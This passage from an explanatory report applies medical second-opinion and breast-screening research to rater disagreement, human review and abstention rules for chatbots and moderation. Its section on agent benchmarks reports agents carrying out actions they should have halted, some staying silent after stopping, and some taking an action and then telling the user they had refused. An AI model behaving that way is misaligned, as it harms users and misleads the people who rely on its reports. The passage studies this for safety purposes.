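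Second opinions also improved the consistency of diagnoses more than their accuracy. Diagnoses from two single readers matched 54.8% of the time, while two diagnoses that each included second opinions matched 64.3% of the time. Agreement therefore rose by 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 3.1. If a developer reports that adjudication raised agreement among raters, that doesn't show that the labels improved by as much.

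Many of the same researchers had already run a similar simulation on breast biopsies. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used 6,900 diagnoses by 115 pathologists. Second opinions helped more here, reducing wrong diagnoses from 24.7% to 18.1%, and both kinds of error became rarer. Getting a second opinion only when the first reader wanted one or the laboratory required it reduced wrong diagnoses to 19.2%. Restricting second opinions to biopsies that the first reader called invasive cancer reduced them only to 23.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

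The exception was atypia, a borderline category between benign tissue and cancer. Single readers misdiagnosed 52.2% of these biopsies, and no strategy reduced the error rate below 34%. In 12% of the simulated panels for atypia, all three readers gave different diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues also found that second opinions improved accuracy on biopsies that the first reader had not considered difficult. A pathologist's doubt is a useful reason to seek a second opinion, but relying on it alone would miss some errors.

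A more experienced second reader can correct a mistake that most first readers make. Pu, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, asked 41 Chinese laboratories to measure markers that guide breast cancer treatment. On one borderline slide, 34 laboratories gave a reading lower than the reference, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error. After experienced pathologists gave second opinions, the number of wrong readings fell to 19. Across all 11 slides, agreement with the reference rose from 81% to 91%. Some of that rise may be circular, because the second readers included pathologists from the centres that had set the reference values.

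### Split readings in breast screening

These studies compare doctors with panels of other doctors. Breast screening provides a better test of whether disagreement is a sign of danger, because programmes can follow women for years and see who develops cancer.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in Norway's national programme. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gave a 2 or higher, the two discussed whether to recall the woman for tests, and consulted a third radiologist if they couldn't agree. The paper's counts give the following picture, with "positive" meaning a score of 2 or higher:

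| Readings | Women | Cancers found after recall | Women not recalled | Later cancers among women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 437,096 | – | 437,096 | 2,385 (0.5%) |
| One positive, one negative | 35,818 | 697 (1.9%) | 27,008 | 340 (1.3%) |
| Both positive | 14,204 | 2,327 (16.4%) | 3,234 | 54 (1.7%) |

The later cancers include those that appeared before the next screening, two years on, and those that radiologists found at it.

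Split readings, in which only one of the two radiologists was suspicious, made up 7.4% of examinations and contained 23% of the cancers found after recall. Recalling women only when both radiologists were suspicious would have missed those 697 cancers. But a split reading indicated a moderate risk, and cancer was more than eight times as common when both readings were positive.

With only two yes-or-no readings, a split is the same as an average of one half. The Norwegian figures therefore show that a single positive reading deserves attention, but not whether disagreement adds information beyond the average. Testing that would take larger panels, such as those in DICES.

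For a safety team, the most useful finding is that women whom the radiologists discussed and decided not to recall had higher odds of later cancer than women with two negative readings. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, their odds of cancer were 2.4 times as high before the next screening and 2.8 times as high at that screening. The disagreement still helped predict cancer after the doctors had settled it. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening these women again after one year, a form of extra oversight. They note that this could also increase false alarms and radiologists' workload, and that some of the later cancers may have been unrelated to the feature that first raised suspicion.

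How much a split reading means depends on what counts as a split. Norway's threshold is low, since a score of 2 means "probably benign". Splits account for a far smaller share of cancers in two English audits. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that 57 of 670 cancers at a London hospital (8.5%) came from split readings. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) put the share in the Coventry area at 3.6%. Of the 5,635 split readings there, 128 turned out to be cancer, or about one in 44.

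Acting on one reader's suspicion also means more referrals. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with discussion raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%, but it took 148 additional referrals to find 37 additional cancers. Two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of those 37, another sign that the value of a second opinion depends heavily on who gives it.

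### AI as one of the readers

Several recent studies have replaced one of the two human readers with AI or added AI as a third reader. They also test what happens when the AI is the one that disagrees.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the mammograms of 45,602 women from two British screening centres and replaced the second reader's original verdict with one from Google's software. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in practice. The AI arrangement detected 49.2% of cancers and two human readers detected 48.0%, with similar rates of false alarms. (Both figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared over the following 39 months.)

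The AI arrangement needed 46% fewer ordinary readings, even after allowing for the women whose images the software couldn't handle. But the software disagreed with people more often than people disagreed with one another, so arbitrations rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only split readings, they rose by 142%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

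The software had also picked up early signs of cancers that people missed. Before arbitration, either the human reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, while two human readers had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. In total, arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer.

The arbitrators often had good reason to do so. Researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the right place along with wrong ones. The software showed a box but no score or explanation, and it didn't compare the image with earlier mammograms, as the arbitrators could. The arbitrators also correctly rejected about three-quarters of the software's false alarms. Still, in 24 women the software had marked only the cancer,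 and the arbitrators dismissed the mark. Disagreement can identify the right cases without preventing harm if the people who resolve it can't tell when the dissenter is right.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both radiologists and added AI. Among 15,356 women in Germany, the three readers together found 115 cancers, ten of which only the software had flagged. Finding those ten required doctors to discuss 861 more cases, or 86 for each additional cancer. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a relatively low-risk type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type, so the case for keeping human readers rests on the types of cancer they catch as well as the total number.

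### Predicting where doctors will disagree

Having two doctors read every case is expensive, and seeking a second opinion only when the first doctor has doubts still requires a first doctor. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict from an image alone whether doctors would disagree about it.

Their main measure of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those the doctors gave an image will differ:

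U = 1 − Σ p_k²,

where p_k is the share of doctors who chose grade k. If doctors split 5–5 between two grades, U is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. If they split 9–1, it is 0.18. Because this score ignores how far apart the grades are, the researchers also used the variance. An even split between grades 1 and 2 has a variance of 0.25, and an even split between grades 1 and 5 has a variance of 4, though U is 0.5 for both.

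A developer can predict U in two ways. In the classifier route, the developer trains a model to predict the share of doctors who will choose each grade, then calculates U from those shares. In the direct route, the developer trains a model to output U directly.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier route overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the model lacks, such as a patient's age or medical history. Suppose two patients have identical images but different histories, and every doctor who knows those histories gives the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3. The doctors agree about each patient, so U is 0 for both. But a classifier given only the image will predict a 50–50 split between the two grades, which gives a U of 0.5, even though the difference is between the patients and not the doctors. The direct route learns the average of the two patients'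 U values, which is 0.

The classifier averages the doctors' opinions over all patients who look alike and then measures the spread of that average, while the direct model measures the spread for each patient and then averages. The first result is at least as large as the second for concave measures such as U and the variance, because pooling different sets of opinions never brings the spread below the average of their separate spreads. For U, the difference equals the variance of each grade's probability among those patients, summed over the grades.

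The paper's simplest example uses two bell curves. Each patient has a measurement o, drawn with equal probability from a curve centred on −1 or one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors see o and guess which curve it came from, choosing the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2o)). The model receives only the absolute value of o.

| Size of o | Share of doctors choosing the more likely curve | True disagreement U | Classifier route | Direct route |
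|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

A patient with a size of 2 could have a measurement of 2 or −2. Doctors are nearly unanimous in both cases, but they choose opposite curves. The classifier can't tell the cases apart, so it predicts an even split and returns the same score for every patient. The direct model predicts the disagreement correctly because its level is the same at 2 and −2.

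The researchers then trained both kinds of model on photographs of the retina. Doctors grade these from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, doctors' grades fell on both sides of that line. The best direct model identified high-disagreement images with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier. When the researchers measured disagreement by variance, the figures were 0.748 and 0.706.

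Most of these images had only one to three grades, which makes U hard to measure. With two grades, the observed U averages half its true value, and with three it averages two-thirds. An image with three grades therefore tends to look more contested than an equally contested image with two. A developer who applied this method to rating data would need to use the same number of raters for every item or correct for the difference.

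Images in a smaller test set typically had more than ten individual grades each, plus a final grade from three doctors who discussed the case. Models were tested on whether they could identify images on which the majority of individual grades differed from the final one. The best direct model had an AUROC of 0.810 and the best classifier 0.790. Disagreement didn't always mean that the most common grade was wrong. In the main dataset, doctors unanimously gave one image grade 1 and gave another a wide range of grades, but both received grade 1 after discussion.

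Raghu and colleagues also ranked the images by how far the individual grades lay from the final grade, and checked how closely each model reproduced that ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the direct models scored between 0.665 and 0.682, and the classifiers between 0.638 and 0.660. For comparison, rankings made from a few doctors' grades per image scored 0.641 with four doctors, 0.676 with five and 0.728 with six. A direct model's ranking was therefore about as close as one made from five doctors' grades, and a classifier's about as close as one made from four. These scores measure how well the models find difficult images, not how well they grade them, and a difference of one doctor corresponds to only a small difference in score.

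The direct route may not have the same advantage for chatbot ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* favours predicting the full range of ratings over predicting their variance. The two results are compatible because Raghu's theorem requires the raters to know more about the case than the model does. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually reads the same text as the reward model, so the theorem usually gives no reason to avoid the classifier route. The theorem would matter if raters also saw the user's history or earlier conversations. However, it doesn't explain all of the direct route's advantage, because that route also did better in a test on artificially blurred pictures, where no information was hidden.

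A large Swedish trial, MASAI, has since used a model to decide which mammograms get a second reader, based on predicted cancer risk rather than predicted disagreement. The model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists' reading work was 44.2% lower with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers appeared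 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with AI. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence that a programme can safely reserve second readers for selected cases. It doesn't show how much the selection contributed, because the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images. The choice of cases depends on the software version. In a later study, the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and a newer version gave 93.5% that score. An update can therefore change which cases get a second reader without any change in policy.

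### From diagnoses to ratings of AI

Rating projects could let raters request a second opinion, as the first reader does, at little cost. A developer with one rater per pair could add a button for "I would want someone else to check this" and pay for further ratings only when a rater presses it. But the button would be more reliable for finding difficult items than contested ones. Raters who are certain that withholding the paracetamol dose is cruel, or that stating it is reckless, have no reason to press it. The developer would still need several ratings on a random sample of items to find the questions on which confident people disagree.

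A review process should also check both safe and unsafe verdicts. If reviewers see only the responses that a rater called unsafe, they can clear some of them but can't catch a dangerous response that the rater passed. The safety labels then become more permissive, just as the skin diagnoses became milder. When reviewers settle a disagreement, the developer should keep the original votes, since the Norwegian women whom radiologists had cleared after a disagreement still had a higher risk.

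The comparison with medicine is weaker when we ask which rater was right. A cancer registry can eventually show which radiologist read a scan correctly. This isn't always possible, even in medicine. Garcia and colleagues point out that when two pathologists disagree, only the tumour's later behaviour can show whose reading was more accurate, and their study didn't track it. A chatbot company rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended. It could look for evidence in some cases, for example by inviting users to join a follow-up study, but people who come to serious harm may be the least likely to respond.

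Evidence about outcomes would settle only part of a value dispute. Suppose research showed that, in every million such conversations, stating the dose leads to one additional fatal overdose and spares 100,000 people a night of needless pain. A rater who had expected thousands of overdoses might switch to Response A. Others could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether the relief justifies the death.

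In a dispute like the one over paracetamol, a third rater also adds only another vote, whereas an experienced pathologist may see something that two colleagues missed. A toxicologist can still help with the factual part by explaining how dangerous a given dose is. But the toxicologist has no special authority on how to weigh one person's death against many people's pain, just as a fourth psychiatrist couldn't have shown whether warmth or caution matters more in a chatbot's answer. The pathology studies take the middle verdict when three readers differ, but there is no middle verdict when the choice is between stating a dose and withholding it.

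Medicine also has value disputes, which screening programmes partly settle in advance. Two radiologists may both put the chance of cancer at 3% but disagree about whether that justifies recalling the woman. A programme can set a common threshold, as Warren's team did for the software by agreeing beforehand how to balance missed cancers, false alarms and arbitrations. Readers then mainly have to judge how suspicious the image looks. Similarly, a chatbot company could ask raters to estimate how likely an answer is to cause an overdose and publish a policy stating how much risk is acceptable, though people would still disagree about the policy.

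The time available also differs, since a woman can wait some days for arbitration, while a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. Second readers therefore suit the preparation of training and test data better than live conversations. In a live conversation, a rule for when to call in a person has to be based on both the harm a mistake could do and the delay and expense of involving someone.

Gathering new evidence is one part of medical practice that does fit a live conversation. In Garcia's study, specialists reviewed 70 breast cancer patients and changed the diagnosis of 30. Re-examining the tissue changed the findings for 14 patients, while additional scans and biopsies found further cancer in 16. Much of the benefit came from the new evidence. A chatbot can't order a scan, but before it answers the paracetamol question it can ask how much the user has already taken and whether they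 are thinking of harming themselves.

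## Rules for abstaining, deferring and adding oversight

A person can't review every chatbot answer before it is sent, so the developer needs a rule for when to ask for human review. Content moderation is a simple version of this problem, because a platform can only leave a comment up, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

### When a review is worth its cost

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compares the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the share of raters who call a comment harmful. Then

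leave up: (cost of a missed harm) × p

remove: (cost of a wrong removal) × (1 − p)

review: a flat cost, whatever the reviewer decides.

Yadav's main example assigns a cost of 5 to a missed harm, 1 to a wrong removal and 0.5 to a review.

| Share calling it harmful (p) | Leave up | Remove | Review | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
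| 17% (one in six) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the comment up when 5p is more than 0.5, so when p is above 0.1. It has a lower expected loss than removal when 1 − p is more than 0.5, so when p is below 0.5. Review is therefore the best choice only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. It reduces the loss most when about one rater in six objects, because both automatic actions then have an expected loss of about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for review.

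When raters split evenly, human review does not lower the expected loss. Missed harms carry so much weight in this example that automatic removal is clearly better than leaving the content up, with an expected loss of 0.50 against 2.50. Review would prevent wrong removals, but it would add as much loss as it prevents.

Disagreement is also a poor guide to the consequences of a decision because it doesn't show which way raters lean. Raters disagree just as much over a comment that 5% of them call harmful as over one that 95% call harmful, but the platform should leave the first up and remove the second. On a yes-or-no question, p, the share of raters who answer yes, already contains all the information in a measure of disagreement.

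The range of disagreement in which review is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a review costs more than 0.83, no comment is worth reviewing. If a missed harm costs 100, as a fatal overdose might, reviews save the most when about one rater in 100 objects, a share too small for any ordinary panel to measure. Even if one rater in six objects, a panel of three would include no objector 58% of the time, and a panel of ten would include none 16% of the time.

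For the paracetamol question, stating the dose is equivalent to leaving a comment up, and withholding it is equivalent to removing the comment. Three of the seven careful raters thought that stating the dose was too dangerous, so p is 0.43. If the loss is 5 for wrongly stating the dose, 1 for wrongly withholding it and 0.5 for a review, the expected loss is 2.14 for stating it, 0.57 for withholding it and 0.50 for a review. If no reviewer were free, the rule would be to withhold the dose, against the majority's judgment. A review would reduce the expected loss by only 0.07 compared with withholding.

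### Value choices and the authority to make them

The rule treats p as the probability that a comment is harmful. That makes sense if raters are guessing at a fact, such as whether a blurred photograph shows a weapon. When they disagree about values, no later discovery will show which raters were right. Yadav acknowledges this and describes the results as expected policy costs for one population of raters, not error rates.

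Removing an evenly split comment then always overrides half of the raters, rather than having a 50% chance of being correct. A company could reasonably want a person to make that decision and be accountable for it, even when human review yields no calculated saving.

Yadav's formula already gives the reviewer this kind of authority, because it counts the reviewer's decision as final and adds no cost for getting it wrong. The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the reviewer is just one more person from the rater pool, who removes the comment with probability p. The expected cost of a review becomes

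0.5 + p(1 − p) + 5p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 6p(1 − p).

When one rater in six objects, this is 1.33, compared with 0.83 for either automatic action, and it is higher than for the better automatic action at every value of p. A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer knows something the raters didn't, such as the user's history, or has the authority to settle the question.

A person with that standing can settle a contested value question for many conversations at once. If 10,000 users a month ask about maximum doses, reviewing every conversation uses 5,000 units. A panel that uses 100 units to decide what the chatbot should tell these users adds only 0.01 units per conversation in the first month and nothing after that. Contested value questions should therefore go mainly to the people who write the policy, and live reviewers should get the cases where facts about the particular user could change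 the answer.

### Separate signals for disagreement and cost

Yadav tested whether one signal could identify both comments that divide people and comments where automatic action is risky. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Most came from a sample chosen to include extra comments that divided raters.

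The audited system is a commercial model, which the paper doesn't name, that returns probabilities instead of text. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, at a cost of $0.000025 per comment. One question asked whether the comment was toxic, and six asked about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. The other three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

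Yadav compared two signals. The first was the model's confidence, measured by how far its answer to the main question lay from 50%. The second was the spread over sub-questions, which is the model's average uncertainty on the six specific kinds of toxicity. The spread can be high even when the model's confidence that a comment is toxic is also high, because its predictions of whether the comment is an insult, a threat or an attack on identity may be uncertain.

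| Way of choosing comments for review | AUROC for finding the most divided quarter | Cost score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread over sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Perfect knowledge of the costs | – | 0.417 |

The model's confidence had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04), while the spread had a correlation of 0.60. For example, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters called toxic.

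The ranking reversed when the goal was to reduce cost. Sending reviewers the comments the model was least confident about beat random choice, while choosing by the spread was hardly better than random. Choosing by confidence achieved only about a third of the improvement over random choice that perfect knowledge would give, though Yadav describes the result as close to the best possible.

Choosing comments by the model's confidence also did well partly by luck. The model overstated toxicity so much that when it scored a comment at 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic. That share is near one in six, where automatic actions have the highest expected loss. When Yadav corrected the probabilities to match the raters, choosing the comments closest to 50% scored 0.554, which was worse than random. Choosing those closest to the one-in-six threshold scored 0.504, the same as the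 raw confidence. A developer with corrected probabilities should therefore ignore confidence and review the comments for which even the better automatic action has the highest expected loss.

Yadav repeated the comparison with 15 combinations of penalties, and choosing reviews by confidence worked better than choosing them by spread in 12. Spread worked better when the penalty for a missed harm was only twice that for a wrong removal, which moves the threshold to one objector in three, nearer to an even split. However, five of the 15 combinations set the penalty for a review at 1. If the penalty for a wrong removal is also 1, no comment is worth reviewing, so those five provide little evidence about how to choose reviews.

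The spread finds divided comments only under narrow conditions. When Yadav computed it from the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets, its AUROC fell to 0.52. Its AUROC was also 0.52 on a second dataset, 7,599 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, even though the model could still tell hateful comments from others. The six useful questions matched the categories that Civil Comments uses. To get the same benefit for a chatbot, a developer would first have to find out what the chatbot's raters disagree about, then write questions about those disagreements.

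Some specialist moderation models could identify disagreement without the extra questions. On 435 comments that several systems scored, using the confidence of Google's Perspective to identify comments that divided raters gave an AUROC of 0.75, and one version of the open-source classifier Detoxify reached 0.77. Both had trained on Civil Comments, so these figures probably overstate their performance, but they also suggest that a model can learn where people disagree if its training data records the disagreement.

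### Predicting how people would divide

A rule that uses p in a live conversation needs a model to predict p, as image models have done for doctors' grades. A simpler option would be to ask a language model how people would vote.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rater disagreement with language models of five sizes in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using data on hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. The average correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.36 to 0.42 for hate speech and 0.10 to 0.18 for HelpSteer2, depending on the prompt and the type of model. A small model trained on human votes reached 0.55 on hate speech but only 0.02 on HelpSteer2.

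Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons on items where people were closely divided. Having them reason for longer rarely helped, but asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models usually worked as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

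On those divided items, the language models were off by 19 to 29 percentage points on average. A fixed answer of "50%" would have been off by at most 17 points, because between a third and a half of raters had taken the minority side on each item. This suggests that the models often didn't recognise when an item was divided. The study used models from around the time of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and newer ones may do better. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) still treats the gap between human and model uncertainty as a problem, and proposes calibration methods to narrow it.

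Another approach uses several models as stand-ins for several raters. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, had eight image classifiers label pictures that many people had also labelled. On 50.4% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H, which show animals and vehicles, the eight models agreed although the people didn't. The figure was 33.5% on FER+, which contains pictures of faces showing emotions.

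The CIFAR-10H figure is less serious than it sounds, because about 51 people labelled each picture and a single dissenter was enough for it to count as divided. If each person made a random error 2% of the time, 64% of pictures would have a dissenter, which is the share the study found. The models' majority label was wrong on only eight of the 5,044 pictures in question.

The faces are better evidence, because each had ten raters at most and emotions are harder to read. People disagreed but the models agreed on 1,195 faces, and the models' majority was wrong on 103 of them. Each model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at between 0.41 and 0.55. A confidence threshold of 95% would have let about half of the faces through without review, and average disagreement among people on those faces was still about 63% of the average for the whole set. The classifiers had learned from one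 label per picture, which didn't show which pictures divide people.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, trained a model on all ten votes for each of about 16,000 video clips of faces. Its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual votes on new clips and an AUROC of 0.79 for separating high disagreement from low.

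Wang and colleagues then let the model skip the 20% of clips that looked riskiest. Its error rate on the rest was 21.5% when it used ordinary confidence to choose which clips to skip, and 22.2% when it used predicted disagreement. The rate fell to 19.4% when predicted disagreement was combined with image quality, stability across different parts of the clip and a measure of how much evidence the model had. They argue that predicted disagreement alone shouldn't trigger abstention, since the model can still usefully describe the mixture when a clear clip shows a mixed expression. Their finding resembles Yadav's, because an error in this test meant a mismatch with the majority label, and the items that divide people aren't always the ones where the model fails to match that label.

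Language models may work better than image classifiers as stand-ins for human raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models used the same written definitions to label texts from 14 political-science studies. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that the three researchers also disagreed about. Clearer definitions raised agreement among people and between people and models, so disagreement can be a sign of an unclear definition as well as a hard text. These results are weaker evidence about disputes over values, because a clearer definition may hide such disputes without resolving them.

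How much models disagree depends on which models are chosen. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels became less accurate as three models disagreed more. It also found that predictions varied little when a model was instructed to imitate particular experts, and much more across models from different companies.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, nevertheless got useful disagreement from a single model on Measuring Hate Speech, the dataset where Yadav's spread had failed. They ran GPT-5.4-Nano five times on each of 1,000 comments, with instructions that stressed harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. In each run, the model decided whether to keep the comment and explained why.

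Wawer and Chudziak compared both the verdicts and the wording of the explanations. If the five runs raise similar considerations but reach different verdicts, they may be weighing the same facts differently, and the researchers suggest sending the comment to a person. If the explanations differ too, the comment may be ambiguous, and more context could help. Combining explanations and verdicts gave an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of comments that most divided people, compared with 0.66 for verdicts alone and 0.61 for the confidence stated by a single run.

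An AUROC of 0.72 still leaves many mistakes. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches about 123 of the 250 most divided comments would also flag 150 of the 750 less divided ones. Explanations written by the same model may also sound alike whatever the reason for the split, so similar wording doesn't prove a conflict of values. The runs gave similar explanations and the same verdict, the pattern that Wawer and Chudziak consider safest to automate, for only 41 of the 1,000 comments.

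### Choosing a response

A prediction that people would divide doesn't determine what the chatbot should do about it. The options impose different costs on the user:

| Response | On the paracetamol question | Cost to the user | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines to discuss doses | No help, and perhaps a worse source or a guess | Harm that nobody could undo |
| Ask | Asks what the user has taken and whether they are safe | An extra message and an intrusive question | Doubt about what the user means |
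| Present several views | Explains the reasons for and against stating the dose | More to read and no clear advice | Questions of opinion |
| Hand over | Brings a pharmacist into the chat | A wait, and a stranger reading the conversation | High stakes, when staff are available |
| Act under closer monitoring | States the dose while a second model watches for signs of danger | Harm may come before anyone steps in | Actions that someone can reverse |

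Presenting several views doesn't settle a dispute about whether to reveal something, such as a dose, because a chatbot that explains both positions must still either state the dose or withhold it. The approach is more attractive when people disagree about a political question.

Asking the user a question can change how many raters object, even though it can't settle a conflict of values. Suppose the user replies that they have taken two tablets for a bad back and are safe. If only 5% of raters would still object to stating the dose, stating it has an expected loss of 0.25 under the rule above. If the user instead says they want to die, 90% might object, and withholding the dose would have an expected loss of 0.10. Both are below the 0.50 loss assigned to a review. The user could lie, and some people will close the chat when they get a question about suicide from a machine.

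Handing conversations over to people requires enough staff. If a service has a million sensitive conversations a day and sends 5% of them to people who spend five minutes on each, it needs about 520 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Closer monitoring needs fewer people, because a second model can watch every flagged conversation and call a person only if the danger grows. It works better for an AI agent that drafts an email or prepares a payment, which a person can still stop, than for the paracetamol question, where the user can act on the figure as soon as it appears.

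A developer would have to measure these drawbacks with real users, for example by asking them a day later whether they got what they needed and, if not, where they went instead.

### How well models hold back

Models are worse at abstaining than at acting. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions nobody should answer definitively. In one example, a user says a vet prescribed a drug at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving its weight. The test counts a caveat or a clarifying question as abstaining, so a model doesn't have to refuse outright.

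The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were good at abstaining on questions with no known answer but poor at it on many others, including subjective questions and ones with missing details. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning text sometimes included doubts but was followed by a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped without causing many more needless abstentions.

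Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can do damage before they stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair includes a reason to stop, such as conflicting records or a missing detail. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have completed. Models had the most trouble stopping when the evidence conflicted, with 28% of pairs correct. They were no more likely to refuse when a task would change something, such as by sending an email, than when it only required a report.

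In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it did nothing harmful but never told the user that it had stopped. In 2.6%, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues ran these tests by May 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

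Neither benchmark uses disagreement among raters as the reason to abstain, though AbstentionBench's subjective questions come close, but their results still affect how a developer should apply a disagreement signal. An instruction to "be careful with contested requests" relies on the model to notice the problem and stop in time. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when the problem appeared only during a task, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of failures and carried on. It would be safer for separate software to check the signal and block the model's answer, or an agent's irreversible action, until the check is complete.

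### Automated judges and divided prompts

Grading a model with AI judges can undo its training to refuse or ask for clarification. *Diverging Preferences* found that its judge usually favoured compliance where raters disagreed. The paper also examined how WildBench's automated judge scored responses to the 50 prompts that the reward model rated most divisive. Where some models complied and others refused, the judge preferred the compliant response every time. On six unclear prompts, at least one model asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred a different response on five of them.

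In a larger comparison, clarifying questions scored an average of 6.94 out of 10, while responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a user who gets several answers at once may not need to write again. But the judge scored one response at a time, so the scores don't reflect whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer. A fairer test would simulate the user's reply and score the whole conversation.

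When raters disagreed about two refusals, the judge chose one that recommended professional help over one that didn't 77% of the time. It chose refusals that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply only 22% of the time. It chose refusals that criticised the user 65% of the time, so a chatbot trained on its choices could learn to criticise users, which few people in distress would want.

If a company has its model refuse every prompt that any rater considers dangerous, a benchmark like WildBench will give the model a lower score for following that policy. *Diverging Preferences* recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks for this reason. That would end the unfair penalty, but then nobody would test how models respond to contested prompts. A developer could instead move those prompts to a separate test and have the judge check each response against the company's written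 policy.

### Use in deployed systems

Some working systems act on disagreement between people. In Norway's breast-screening programme, radiologists discuss every examination they disagree about. Dataset projects do something similar. *OMIBench* (2026) describes a process that automatically sent an item to a senior reviewer when two ratings differed by two points or more, or when one person called it valid and another didn't.

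It remains unknown whether any deployed chatbot or moderation system uses rater disagreement as a trigger, because companies rarely publish their routing rules. OpenAI re-routes ChatGPT conversations because they are sensitive, not because raters disagree. The rules from Yadav and from Wawer and Chudziak worked on stored comments, not in a running service.

A company could test the predictor without changing any answers by running it in the background for a month and recording which conversations it would have flagged. Reviewers would then read 500 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones on the same topics with similar predicted harm, without knowing which were which, and mark every answer they would have changed. If they marked about as many answers in both groups, the predictor would be adding reviews without finding more mistakes.

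## Errors that raters share, and raters who misreport

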